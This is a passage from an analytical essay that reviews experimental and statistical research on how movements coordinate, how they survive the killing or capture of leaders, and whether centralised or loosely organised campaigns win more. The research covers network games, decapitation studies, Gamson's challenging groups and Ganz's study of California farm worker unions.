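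Marvin Shaw also found that the centre's advantage can reverse. When he gave groups arithmetic problems instead of symbols to match, those without a centre tended to finish sooner. He attributed this to "saturation", meaning that the person in the middle had more messages and demands than they could handle. Similarly, in a small pilot by Crino, White and Porfert, published in *Simulation*, the chain outperformed the wheel when people in separate offices ran an invented business by telephone. Working out the terms of a truce is more like these tasks than like finding a shared symbol. But the arithmetic was hard only because it took a lot of work, and everyone wanted the same answer.

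### Agreement when people want different things

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) studied groups whose members disagreed. They had 36 students play 81 games on computers in one session. In each game, the students had one minute to agree unanimously on red or blue, and each could see only the current choices of their own contacts. One student might earn $1.25 if everyone chose blue and $0.75 if everyone chose red, while another had the opposite payments. If one person held out, nobody earned anything.

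The students reached unanimity in 55 of the 81 games. In 27 of the games, the researchers gave the best-connected 6, 9 or 14 players one colour preference and everyone else the other. The group agreed in 24 of these, each time on the well-connected minority's colour. Typically, most players began with the majority's colour and then switched. The minority had no authority and could not send messages, but many other players could see what its members chose.

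In the remaining 54 games, two camps of 18 wanted opposite colours. The students agreed in 20 of 27 games when the network had hubs, but in only 11 of 27 when the links were random, although the number of links was almost the same. Hubs also make a network easier for an enemy to break up, so this result is the closest these experiments come to a direct trade-off between survival and strategic capacity. Contact between the camps also helped. The students agreed in 14 of 18 games when most of a typical player's contacts belonged to the other camp, and in 17 of 36 otherwise.

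The same students played all 81 games, so the games are not independent tests. The payments also made compromise unusually attractive, since a player who gave in still earned at least 50 cents and a player who refused earned nothing. Committed holdouts were therefore rare, and only 5 of the 26 failures came from players who defied all their contacts for more than the last two seconds. The nine villages that reject the truce have no such reason to give in, because they expect a false truce to be worse than none.

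Minorities do not usually win such games. In *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* (2023), another coordination experiment, the majority won in 83.9 per cent of the groups that reached consensus. Kearns and colleagues, by contrast, had given their minority the best positions in the network.

A group may be able to get some of the benefit of hubs by using messages that everyone can read. *Does communication help people coordinate?* (2017) describes similar games with 20 players who could also send messages. Messages to a player's own contacts did not make agreement more likely, but messages to the whole group did, whether or not the players' interests conflicted. This fits the theory of common knowledge.

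Experiments give less support to the idea that tight circles of friends make joint action easier. In *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013), people played the Stag Hunt, a game in which everyone does best by taking a risk together but anyone who takes it alone loses out. Players in networks full of tight circles reached the better outcome no more often than players in random networks. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) likewise found that the shape of a 24-person network had no significant effect on how much people contributed to a common good. These experiments don't refute Chwe's example, in which people don't know who is willing to protest, because neither reproduced it.

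Groups without a leader can abandon one consensus and unite behind another, as an experiment in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality* (2026) shows. Participants paid a small fee to vote for one of two options and earned one and a half times the fee if they sided with the majority. They could also abstain for free, and between rounds they saw an unreliable sample of the previous votes. Groups moved from one consensus to the other through rounds in which many people abstained. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, each consensus lasted a much shorter time. However, the options were interchangeable, and switching did not require anyone to admit that months of sacrifice had been wasted.

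### Whether dense links help people find good solutions

A movement also has to find methods that work, and it is not obvious how closely linked its members should be while they search. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a desert map for hidden oil. Each player had 15 rounds and could see where three others had drilled and what they had earned. Groups whose links spread news quickly did better. An earlier computer simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found that such networks did worse in the long run. The usual explanation for the simulation's result is that when news travels fast, everyone copies the first decent solution and stops looking for a better one.

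Brackbill and Centola's *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) then found that the slower networks did better in every trial of a data science competition. Simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* offer one way to reconcile the results. As the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* explains, fast networks are better if people adopt the most common solution, and slow ones are better if they copy the best performer. The simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds that fully linked groups can get both benefits if their members first work on solutions together and copy one another only later.

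Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, divided search into gathering facts and proposing theories. In their 16-person networks, dense clusters led people to gather more varied facts but propose less varied theories. If that carries over to protest, a movement made up of tight circles could know a lot about what the police are doing while most of its members share one idea about how to respond.

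A centre may help a group search only if information flows both ways. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* reports that a centre helps in two-way networks but not in the one-way networks typical online, where a core reaches many people without hearing from them. If so, an account with a million followers would be a poor substitute for a committee that receives reports.

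### How well-placed outsiders can sway or help a group

Influence can be lopsided even when everyone has the same number of links, unlike in the colour games, where a minority was well connected. Alexander Stewart and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 2,520 people. They assigned players to two equally large parties and controlled whose voting intentions each player could see. Players wanted their own party to win but also had a reason to join a broad consensus. The arrangement of links alone could tilt the result towards one party, which the researchers called "information gerrymandering". A few zealots who never changed their vote could also produce this effect if they occupied the right positions.

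Such distortions need not be common. *How a minority can win* (2021) simulated voter turnout among 100 people. The minority won with certain combinations of links within and between the camps, but the majority won with most of the others. People can add to the distortion themselves. In a laboratory election reported in *News We Like to Share* (Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019), players shared news that favoured their own party more often than unfavourable news, and voted as if biased news were reliable.

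Adding a few bots to a group can also help it coordinate. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for 230 games on networks of 20. Each player had to choose a colour different from those of all their contacts within five minutes. A group could get stuck in a position that no single player could improve. In some games the researchers replaced three people with bots, simple programs that saw only their own contacts' colours. Some bots always chose the colour with the fewest clashes, while others picked at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time.

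Bots that acted at random 10 per cent of the time and held the three best-connected positions cut the median solution time from 232 to 103 seconds. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for groups of humans only. The bots occasionally made choices that looked wrong locally, which got their human contacts out of dead ends, and the effect spread to people who were not in contact with a bot. The bots helped as much as three fixed players whose colours the researchers had taken from a known solution, so a little randomness in the best-connected positions worked as well as planning with complete knowledge.

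This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the all-human groups. However, a joint test of all the conditions suggested that the differences were real, and a further experiment with 340 people gave similar results when players knew about the bots. But the players all had the same goal, and the bots were designed to be harmless. The positions that let them help would be just as useful to a saboteur. In a later experiment, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots changed who was linked to whom, and the share of people cooperating rose from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent during the game.

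### From the laboratory to a movement

These experiments measure how well groups coordinate while their links are intact. Leavitt never removed the person in the middle partway through the trials to see what the other four would do, and Kearns and colleagues never deleted the hubs during a game. No group therefore had to coordinate while coping with the loss of its central members. The evidence that relying on hubs is dangerous comes from the mathematical models.

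The experimenters also supplied the goal. Leavitt's groups had a correct answer to find, and the students in the colour games had two options and a fixed rule for when they had agreed. A movement must first decide what it wants, who counts as a member and what share of members must agree. People at Gezi Park could not settle these questions. Because the experiments settled them in advance, they cannot test a movement's ability to set aims.

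The experiments also do not test whether an agreement lasts. In the colour games, the agreement took effect and the game ended as soon as all 36 screens matched, so nobody could break the agreement later. The groups were also small enough that sending one more message took almost no effort, and nobody risked prison by sending it.

Because conditions in the laboratory were easier than those a movement faces, the groups' failures are stronger evidence about movements than their successes. Leavitt's circle groups failed to get organised even though their members were honest, shared a goal and faced no enemy, so a movement has little reason to expect goodwill to produce a procedure in worse conditions. The students' willingness to give up their preferred colour is weaker evidence that a movement's members would compromise, because giving way cost each student a dollar at most.

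## Statistics on groups whose leaders were killed or captured

The laboratory experiments never removed the central person from a working group, but governments have done so hundreds of times, mostly to terrorist groups and guerrilla armies. The researchers Jenna Jordan, Bryan Price and Patrick Johnston have counted what happened afterwards. Jordan found that groups usually withstand the loss of a leader, while Price and Johnston found that such a loss often helps to end them.

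### How long groups last after losing a leader

In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jordan examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 and found that most of the groups had not collapsed within two years. According to a summary in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), 70 per cent of the groups that never lost a leader collapsed, a higher share than among those that lost one. This raised the possibility that killing or arresting a leader invigorates a group.

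That comparison is misleading on its own. The police have many more chances to catch the leader of a group that lasts thirty years than of one that lasts six months. Long-lived groups will therefore be over-represented among those that lost a leader, even if the loss had no effect on them.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) avoided this problem by asking how likely a group that still existed was to end in any given year. He collected data on 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, nearly all of which had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone. The data include 204 killings or captures of top leaders. Price counted a group as ended if it went two years without an attack.

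Groups that had lost a leader in this way were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not, depending on whether Price assumed that the effect lasted for one year, two years or indefinitely. But only 40 of the 131 groups that had lost a leader ended within two years, so the other 91 would be failures under Jordan's test.

The effect also depends on how old the group is. In Price's model, losing a leader multiplies the risk of ending by

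e^(2.17 − 0.073 × age in years)

This risk ratio is nearly 9 for a new group and about half that after ten years. Price concluded that after about twenty years the loss may have no effect at all. But the equation still gives a doubled risk at twenty years, and the ratio does not fall to 1 until about thirty, so Price presumably wrote "may" because few groups last that long.

Governments also choose when to target leaders, and may do so when they are already winning. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) addresses this problem by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, agents working for the US army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. If chance determines which leaders escape, the groups whose leaders escaped show what would have happened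 to the other groups if their leaders had escaped too.

In a sample of 90 guerrilla campaigns between 1975 and 2003, Johnston found 118 attempts to kill or capture leaders, of which 46 succeeded. A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These differences are large, since in an average year only about 9 per cent of campaigns ended and about 5 per cent ended in a government victory.

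Successful and failed attempts to remove leaders occurred in similar countries and terrain, although the countries with successes tended to have larger populations. Johnston also compared failed attempts with similar years in which nobody tried to remove a leader, and found little difference. The gap between successes and failures therefore doesn't seem to come from failed attempts provoking a backlash.

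Every government victory in these data also counts as an ending, so the increase in victories accounts for the whole increase in endings. The data provide no evidence that removing a leader made a negotiated peace more likely.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), Jordan examined a much larger dataset of 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 and still found no significant effect on how long groups survived. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were the least likely to fall apart, and the most active groups became even more active after losing a leader. Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results.

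| Study | Organisations | Leaders removed | Main comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan (2009) | Terrorist groups, 1945–2004 | Top and second-tier | Groups that kept their leaders | Few collapse within two years |
| Price | Terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Top only | Groups of any age that had not lost a leader | Risk of ending 3.6 to 6.7 times as high |
| Johnston | Guerrilla campaigns, 1975–2003 | Top only | Failed attempts | Government victory 32 points more likely |
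| Jordan (2019) | Terrorist groups, 1970–2016 | Top and other senior | Groups that kept their leaders | No significant effect on survival |

The results probably depend a great deal on which leaders a study counts. *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Jordan's book, puts the number of groups in her data at 180, which works out at about seven removals per group. Many of those removed must have been deputies or later leaders, and a group can usually spare a deputy more easily than its founder. In *Article Review 15*, a review of her two critics, Jordan (2012) defended counting such people because the United States was targeting them. She argued that looking only at top leaders could make decapitation seem more effective than it is, and that many removals after 2003, when Johnston's data end, had not weakened the group much.

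Price and Jordan also disagreed about how long to wait before judging whether the loss of a leader had weakened a group. Price compared the two-year test to rejecting chemotherapy because of its short-term side effects. Jordan replied that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible.

Price's result could also have the causation backwards, if groups that are already failing are more likely to have their leaders caught. To check this, he looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, unrelated to anything the police did. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader in this way. This supports his argument, but it rests on at most sixteen deaths and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Johnston's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem. Jordan objects that a group whose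 leader survives one attempt may have lost other leaders before, so researchers also need to look at groups that have never lost one.

The findings conflict less after accounting for the groups' ages. Jordan noted in her review that Price's twenty-year threshold matched her own results. A young group that loses its founder is in serious danger, but an old group that loses one of its commanders usually is not. A study's average therefore depends partly on how many groups of each kind it includes.

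None of these measures shows whether a group achieved its aims. Price's statistics treat the FMLN, a guerrilla coalition in El Salvador, as having ended in 1991, when it signed a peace agreement with the government. A group that cannot make peace and keeps planting bombs for another decade counts as a survivor, so readers could mistake an inability to negotiate for resilience.

### Groups that can replace their leaders

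*Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan, 2014) attributed some groups' resilience to bureaucracy and support from the surrounding community. Bureaucratic groups divide up their work, follow set procedures and know who takes over when a leader dies. Community support brings in recruits and money. This explanation fits poorly with the popular claim about leaderless organisations, because neither factor requires a group to be leaderless and bureaucracy is close to the opposite of what Beam recommended.

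Her book added ideology as a third factor, arguing that followers of an established religious or separatist cause do not need a leader to explain it to them. The evidence for this factor is less consistent. Price found that religious groups were generally long-lived, but were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader.

In a 2010 report for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, political scientist Austin Long used the German army's elite Grossdeutschland Division to explain why bureaucracy helps organizations survive the loss of leaders. Between May 1942 and May 1945, the division lost three or four times as many officers as it had started with. In November 1942, one battalion lost its commander, his adjutant and every company and platoon commander in a twenty-minute Russian barrage. In 1943, one company had ten leaders in about six weeks. The division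 still fought effectively until almost the end of the war.

Long credited its institutionalisation, which he says requires a hierarchy with specialised jobs and authority that comes with the post. Soldiers obeyed a new company commander because he held that post, even if they had never met him. A leader who relies on charisma cannot hand over authority so easily, because the successor has to win the followers over again.

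He then compared armed groups in Iraq. Al-Qaeda in Iraq had separate officials for administration, military operations and media, kept records and ran specialised units that raised money or brought in foreign fighters. It kept fighting after repeated losses. The Falluja Shura Council, which was at least as strong in 2004, depended on the personal standing of the cleric Abdullah Janabi and collapsed after he fled the country. A tribal alliance against al-Qaeda in Ramadi collapsed after al-Qaeda killed one of its leaders and drove another into exile.

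Outside protection could partly make up for weak institutions. When al-Qaeda killed Sattar al-Rishawi, a leader of the later Ramadi resistance, in 2007, many of his tribesmen had already joined the police or similar units with American help. Long thought his death did much less damage than it would have a year earlier. He called his evidence "suggestive at best", and the groups also differed in more than bureaucracy. For example, al-Qaeda in Iraq could draw on an international movement, while the Falluja council lost its city in the same offensive that drove out Janabi.

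An organisation can also become more institutionalised because it loses a leader. In the reviews of Jordan's book, Craig Whiteside described how al-Qaeda in Iraq responded to the killing of its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in 2006. The group set criteria for choosing leaders, replaced him with a little-known bureaucrat and reorganised itself as the Islamic State of Iraq. By 2019 its successor, the Islamic State, was confident enough in the office to announce a new caliph without revealing who he was. Whiteside thought these handovers had worked mainly because the group avoided charismatic leaders.

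The main drawback of institutionalisation is that it weakens secrecy. Price argued that clandestine leaders avoid writing down procedures because the police may capture the documents, and avoid training successors because a capable deputy might overthrow them. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared none of his lieutenants to take over, and Johnston noted that his capture in 1992 crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan replied that many terrorist groups accept the risk, and cited captured records showing that al-Qaeda in Iraq had become bureaucratic despite the danger. When a group has a clear line of succession, its enemy also knows who can make or accept an offer, so a group that takes the risk can become better able to act strategically as well as to survive.

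### Whether decentralisation helps is still unclear

Groups with no leader at all do not appear among the cases of decapitation because they have no leader to lose. Price also excluded lone attackers. His only measure of structure, which he admitted was weak, was whether a group had one leader or several. This made no significant difference to survival.

Johnston doubted that decentralised groups are more resilient. He thought that isolated cells would struggle to communicate safely and to organise anything large or sophisticated. Jordan distinguished groups that were already decentralised from groups that a government had broken up. Her case studies suggested that the already decentralised groups cope better with losing a leader, though she agreed that the loss might weaken the others. Case studies cannot show how common this difference is, but it is plausible, because a local unit that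 has always raised its own money and chosen its own commander has less to learn after the centre disappears.

Secret groups are also hard to classify correctly. Before American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, some analysts regarded al-Qaeda as a "leaderless jihad". Files from his house showed that he was still closely involved in planning attacks. Al-Qaeda survived his death, but as an organisation with a leader, and it named his successor about six weeks later.

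### Survival without control over violence

A group that survives the loss of its leaders may still lose control of its members. Abrahms and Potter (2015), in *Explaining Terrorism*, argued that ordinary fighters have stronger incentives to attack civilians than their leaders do, so violence against civilians should increase when leaders are weak. Abrahms also argued, in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015), that such attacks usually backfire by hardening governments against concessions. A leader who understands this has a reason to restrain fighters, but can do so only if they obey.

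Abrahms and Potter tested the argument in three ways. Among militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa, those without centralised leadership were more likely to attack civilians. In the border region between Afghanistan and Pakistan, groups became much less selective in their violence after drone strikes had damaged their leadership. In a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, they attributed its turn to terrorism in the early 2000s to pressure on its leaders, which left junior members free to do what they already wanted.

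Broken communications may have the same effect as the death of leaders. An earlier version of the research, described in Stam and Potter (2013), *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, covered more than a hundred groups. It found that attacks on civilians were just as common when groups had leaders who could not get tactical instructions to their fighters.

The drone evidence is more informative than the comparison between groups, because groups with and without central leadership may differ in many other ways. Even so, a group that has lost its best planners may attack markets because it can no longer attack army bases, rather than because its members disobeyed orders. Revenge could also play a part, and surviving leaders may approve of it.

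*Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) compares successful and failed attempts at targeted killing, much as Johnston did. Groups became less selective in their violence after the successful attempts. A general escalation in the fighting is less likely to explain this change, since governments were attacking in both cases. The comparison does not show whether the cause was loss of control or loss of skill.

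These results are compatible with Johnston's finding, adjusted for region and type of attempt, that insurgents carried out fewer attacks after losing a leader. A group can attack less often while also choosing its targets less carefully.

The second change may matter more, however, for a movement that needs a truce. Suppose most village leaders in the valley of forty villages want to accept the army's offer but have lost contact with their own fighters. An ambush by a single group could persuade the commander that the leaders are lying, even if the villages carry out far fewer attacks than before. Killing or capturing an enemy's leaders can damage its ability to surrender or settle as well as its ability to fight.

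### The 2026 campaign against Iran

In 2026 the United States and Israel used decapitation against a state, Iran. The Libertarian Institute's *Why Does America Keep Testing Failed ‘Decapitation’ Strategies?* called the campaign the most ambitious test of the doctrine in history and its early results deeply troubling. The article is an opinion piece from an organisation that opposes American military intervention, and it was written during the campaign. It also describes a growing research consensus against decapitation, which overlooks Price and Johnston.

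Iran is a test of institutionalisation more than of leaderlessness. A state has ministries, a chain of command and legal procedures for filling vacant offices. If it survives the death of senior leaders, that is roughly what Long's argument would predict, and it is weak evidence of how a movement without offices would cope.

If a missile crew keeps firing after losing contact with its headquarters, that does not prove the crew is decentralised. It may be following orders it received before the war, obeying a successor through a channel that outsiders have not noticed, or acting on its own initiative. Observers cannot tell which from the firing alone.

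The difference becomes clearer when a government tries to stop the fighting. A crew that answers to a successor can receive a new order, but a crew relying on standing orders has to learn that they no longer apply and have reason to believe the message is genuine. To find out which system was operating, investigators would need the original orders, a record of when communications failed, and evidence of how quickly units obeyed a ceasefire, because the number of missiles fired after a strike on the leadership is not enough to tell.

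### What armed groups can tell us about unarmed movements

None of these datasets covers the jailing of protest leaders. Price selected groups that had killed people or appeared on official terrorism lists, and Johnston included only cases with a guerrilla campaign. The datasets therefore cannot show how large the effects would be for a movement that organises strikes or marches.

Price's theory suggests that an open, unarmed movement should withstand arrests better than a terrorist group. He argued that terrorist groups are vulnerable because they are violent, secret and held together by values, and that decapitation tends to fail against organisations with only one or two of these features. Drug cartels, for example, are violent and secret, but the money attracts new leaders. An open, unarmed movement has only the third feature. It can also elect deputies publicly and publish its rules,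 which a secret group cannot safely do. But followers who joined because they admired a particular person may not follow the deputy.

Jordan disputed Price's claim that terrorist groups in general depend on charisma, pointing out that some rely on rules or tradition and that rewards can also motivate members. If she is right, an organisation's use of violence is a poor guide to how easily it can replace its leaders. A better test for both armed and unarmed groups would be whether members will accept instructions from whoever holds the leader's position.

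A jailed leader may still be able to send messages, become a symbol or negotiate with the government, as the case histories of Poland's Solidarity union and the first Palestinian intifada help show. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing terrorist leaders, but he measured only whether their groups ended. For a protest movement, it could matter more whether the government keeps jailed leaders alive and eventually has to talk to them.

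A useful study of jailed protest leaders would need to compare arrests with narrow escapes, as Johnston did. It would also need a different measure of success. Unarmed movements need large numbers of people, and arrests may frighten many of them away even if the organisers are easy to replace. But turnout can also fall because the government has conceded. Researchers would have to record whether the movement could still choose a demand, call off an action and hold the government to a promise after its leaders were jailed.

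## Comparisons of centralised and loosely organised campaigns

The decapitation studies mostly recorded how long groups lasted. Other researchers have compared what groups won, which is a closer measure of strategic capacity, although winning also depends on the opponent.

### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

The American sociologist William Gamson made the first systematic comparison in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample of groups that had challenged the powerful in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and traced the histories of 53 of them. Gamson counted two kinds of success (Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it claimed to represent gained something.

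A group can win acceptance without winning benefits for its people, or the reverse. Opponents "co-opt" a group when they accept it but provide no benefits, and "pre-empt" it when they provide benefits but don't accept it. A leaderless movement can hardly win acceptance, because it has no spokesman for opponents to accept, but they can still pre-empt it.

Gamson called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution or charter, a formal list of members and at least three levels, such as national officers, chapter heads and ordinary members. He called it centralised if one leader or committee, rather than the local chapters, held the power to decide. He also recorded whether each group had split into factions.

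Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports that 49 per cent of the groups Gamson studied won most or all of the advantages they sought. Roughly 60 per cent of bureaucratic groups succeeded, compared with 40 per cent of the others. About two-thirds of centralised groups succeeded, compared with about a third of decentralised ones. The largest gap was between groups that split into factions, of which fewer than a quarter succeeded, and those that held together, of which about 70 per cent did. Gamson's explanation was that bureaucracy keeps members ready to act, while central power helps to settle internal quarrels.

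Success could also have made groups more organised and united, rather than the reverse. A winning group attracts members and money and can afford an office, while a losing group has more to quarrel about. The sample was small enough that reclassifying a handful of groups would eliminate some of the differences, and critics complained that trade unions made up a large part of it. Gamson also compared only organisations. Even the loosest of them was more organised than the crowd in Gezi Park, so his figures cannot show how a movement with no organisation would have done.

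Gamson published his data, and others reanalysed it. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups trying to replace or destroy their opponents usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than those fighting alone. Giugni's summary of their results adds the absence of factions, limited goals and a willingness to use sanctions, but not bureaucracy or centralisation. Frey and colleagues later reanalysed the data using three versions of the sample, and again singled out factional splits and the aim of replacing the opponent. The firmest result in Gamson's data is therefore that united groups do better, and central command is only one possible way of staying united.

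### Goldstone on timing

The sociologist Jack Goldstone rejected even the general conclusion. In 1980 he reanalysed the same groups and found that neither their organisation nor their tactics affected their success. He examined when each group won, using a model in which success depends partly on chance. If organisation helps, well-organised groups should tend to win sooner than loose ones, but Goldstone found no link between organisation and the timing of success. He credited broad national crises instead. On this view, a government may ignore a group for twenty years and then give way during a war or a depression, however the group is organised.

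Other reanalyses disagreed. Mirowsky and Ross concluded that things under the protesters' control, above all their beliefs and goals, mattered more than outside support or the general situation. Gamson had found that political crises seemed to affect results. Frey and colleagues suggested combining the two explanations, which seems sensible, because a crisis may create an opening that only some groups can use. Statistics on 53 groups spread over a century and a half are poorly suited to testing this, which would require comparing several organisations facing the same crisis at the same time.

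### The argument that organisation drains disruption

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who had worked with the American welfare rights movement, thought that building organisations could do harm. Their book *Poor People's Movements* (1977) argued that poor people win concessions by disruption, which means withholding what institutions need from them, such as work, rent or obedience to the law. They argued that moments when many people are ready to do this are rare and short, and that organisers waste them on signing up members. Officials offer the new organisation money and meetings while the unrest lasts, its leaders steer people off the streets to protect those gains, and officials stop listening once the unrest ends.

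A 1936 strike at the Goodyear tyre company in Akron, Ohio, illustrates the danger. According to LAWCHA's *Adolph Germer Is Not a Model for a Renewed Labor Movement* (2026), a polemic from an association of labour historians, the union adviser Adolph Germer wanted the union to offer Goodyear a weak settlement drafted by a federal mediator, hoping the company would refuse it and look unreasonable. He never asked the workers, who voted the plan down at a mass meeting. A few weeks later he urged them to accept the company's counteroffer, but they refused that too and, according to the article, won despite him.

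The strikers had a union and a meeting with the authority to accept or reject terms for everyone, so they were not leaderless. The episode is a weak argument against organisation, though it is a good one against an adviser who does not consult the members.

The wider evidence on strikes also counts against Piven and Cloward. Giugni cites a study of late nineteenth-century Massachusetts which found that union-backed strikes lasted longer and succeeded more often. In France, Edward Shorter and Charles Tilly found that high union membership tended to produce compromises. Piven and Cloward might see a compromise as lost momentum, but the forty villages in the valley are unable to reach one.

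Disruption is not always the best method. Fuller describes research on homeless people's organisations in which disruptive groups succeeded if they had allies on the city council, while quiet ones succeeded in cities that already had an agency for homelessness. Opponents also learn to cope with disruptive tactics. The American civil rights movement lost momentum after officials found ways to weaken bus boycotts, and regained it with the sit-ins of 1960. A movement that relies on disruption therefore has to keep changing its tactics, which Tufekci thought networked movements could not do.

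### Rival unions in the California fields

*Why David Sometimes Wins* (Ganz, 2009) compares three organisations that faced the same opponents while trying to organise California's farm workers in the early 1960s. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, had launched a drive through its Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee (AWOC). The Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, already represented 50,000 workers in canneries, packing houses and food processing. The National Farm Workers Association (NFWA), led by Cesar Chavez, was a small ethnic community association with uncertain funding. Attempts to build a lasting farm workers' union had failed since 1900 because growers could bring in new immigrants and count on political support.

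In 1965 the government programme that had supplied growers with Mexican labourers ended. Filipino grape workers persuaded AWOC to authorise a strike by 800 people for $1.40 an hour, and a week later the NFWA joined the strike with 2,000 Mexican workers. The Tom & Ethel Bradley Center's *Towards a Social Movement, Fall 1965* quotes Ganz on three differences in how the two organisations ran the strike. AWOC kept its pickets in fixed places, while the NFWA's moved around. AWOC paid its organisers and strikers from a federation fund, while the NFWA had to build a network of supporters. AWOC described the strike as an ordinary labour dispute, while the NFWA described it as the birth of a movement with religious and ethnic roots and a debt to the civil rights struggle.

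The NFWA also called a consumer boycott of Schenley Industries, a drinks company that grew grapes near Delano. In March 1966 strikers set out to walk 300 miles from Delano to the state capital, drawing crowds and press coverage on the way. On 3 April, when the marchers were still a week from the capital, Schenley's lawyer telephoned Chavez. After three days of negotiation, the company signed the first real union contract in California farm labour. The union later absorbed AWOC, and an international boycott brought the whole table grape industry under contract in 1970. By 1977 the union, renamed the United Farm Workers, had more than 100 contracts and over 50,000 dues-paying members, and a state law protected farm workers' right to bargain.

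Ganz attributes the result to "strategic capacity", by which he means a leadership team's ability to devise good strategy. This is narrower than the definition given earlier, which includes four abilities. He says strategic capacity depends on the team's motivation, relevant knowledge and ability to learn from what happens, and he traces these to who the leaders were and how they worked together.

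The first difference was in the leaders' ties. The NFWA leaders' strong ties to farm workers gave them a personal reason to persist and a sense of what workers would respond to. Their weaker ties to churches, students, civil rights groups and other unions brought information and tactics that none of them would have had alone. For example, someone who knows church life can turn a strike march into a pilgrimage. AWOC and Teamster leaders mostly knew other union people. Ganz thinks the mix of ties also helped the NFWA's team recognise that farm workers presented a new problem, while its rivals kept applying methods that had worked in factories.

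A team benefits from varied knowledge only if its members can use it. Ganz argues that deliberation must be regular, open to dissent and authoritative, so that people discuss decisions they can make and will carry out. He prefers negotiation followed by a vote over consensus or orders from one leader, because voting lets the group act without requiring the minority to change its mind. The crowd in Gezi Park held open discussions for nine hours, but those discussions were not authoritative in Ganz's sense.

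Accountability gave leaders a reason to listen. Leaders who were elected by members, or who founded the organisation, tend to know their members better than officials appointed by a distant headquarters. The source of funding has a similar effect. An organisation that depends on its members and supporters for money soon notices if a strategy is failing to attract them, whereas one that lives on outside grants can repeat the same mistake for as long as the grants last. The NFWA's poverty helped it in this way, up to a point.

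The comparison shows that an organisation with a centre can spread knowledge and judgment among several people and still sign a contract. It does not set a leaderless movement against a centralised one, because all three organisations had a centre. Sharing knowledge and judgment in this way may also help a team cope with a leader's absence. Fuller recounts how Martin Luther King's colleagues in Birmingham, Alabama, argued in 1963 over whether to let children join the demonstrations. While King was away giving a speech, other leaders let them join. He accepted the decision when he returned, and the campaign succeeded in disrupting the city.

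Ganz's design deals with Goldstone's objection better than Gamson's did, since all three organisations could take advantage of the end of the labour programme and the rise of the civil rights movement. But Ganz worked for the union from 1965 to 1981, knew who had won before he began, and says he did not test the effect of any single factor. The legal conditions were also not quite equal. Federal labour law did not cover the farm workers' union, so it could use secondary boycotts, which target businesses that deal with a grower (Ganz 2000, *Five Smooth Stones*). The law barred the other two unions from using them. Ganz replies that they could still have asked consumers to stop buying grapes, but did not.

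In a rival account, the leaders matter less. A libcom.org *Book review* of Frank Bardacke's history *Trampling Out the Vintage* says that Chavez's organisation was a step or two behind the workers' own wave of strikes from 1959 to 1962. If so, some of the credit Ganz gives to strategy belongs to people who were ready to strike anyway. But that would not explain why AWOC, which was in the fields during those years, failed to benefit.

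The union later lost much of what it had won. Ganz argues that its leaders became accountable to Chavez rather than to the members, and that a narrower inner circle heard less dissent. Wells and Villarejo (2004) likewise found that the farm labour movement's own strategic choices sometimes did more than the political climate to weaken its position after the state law passed. An organisation can evidently keep its central leadership and still become worse at strategy.

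Evidence from other settings is thinner. A later study by Andrews, Ganz and their colleagues found that civic associations were more effective if they had committed activists, built up their organisation and ran strong programmes. These factors mattered in addition to money and favourable conditions. But the P3 Lab, a research group at Johns Hopkins University, says knowledge of how movements can develop strategic capacity is still limited.

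### Why nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has compiled the most widely used data on campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence. According to Waging Nonviolence, Chenoweth's early work covered 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reported that it had fallen below 34 per cent since 2010.

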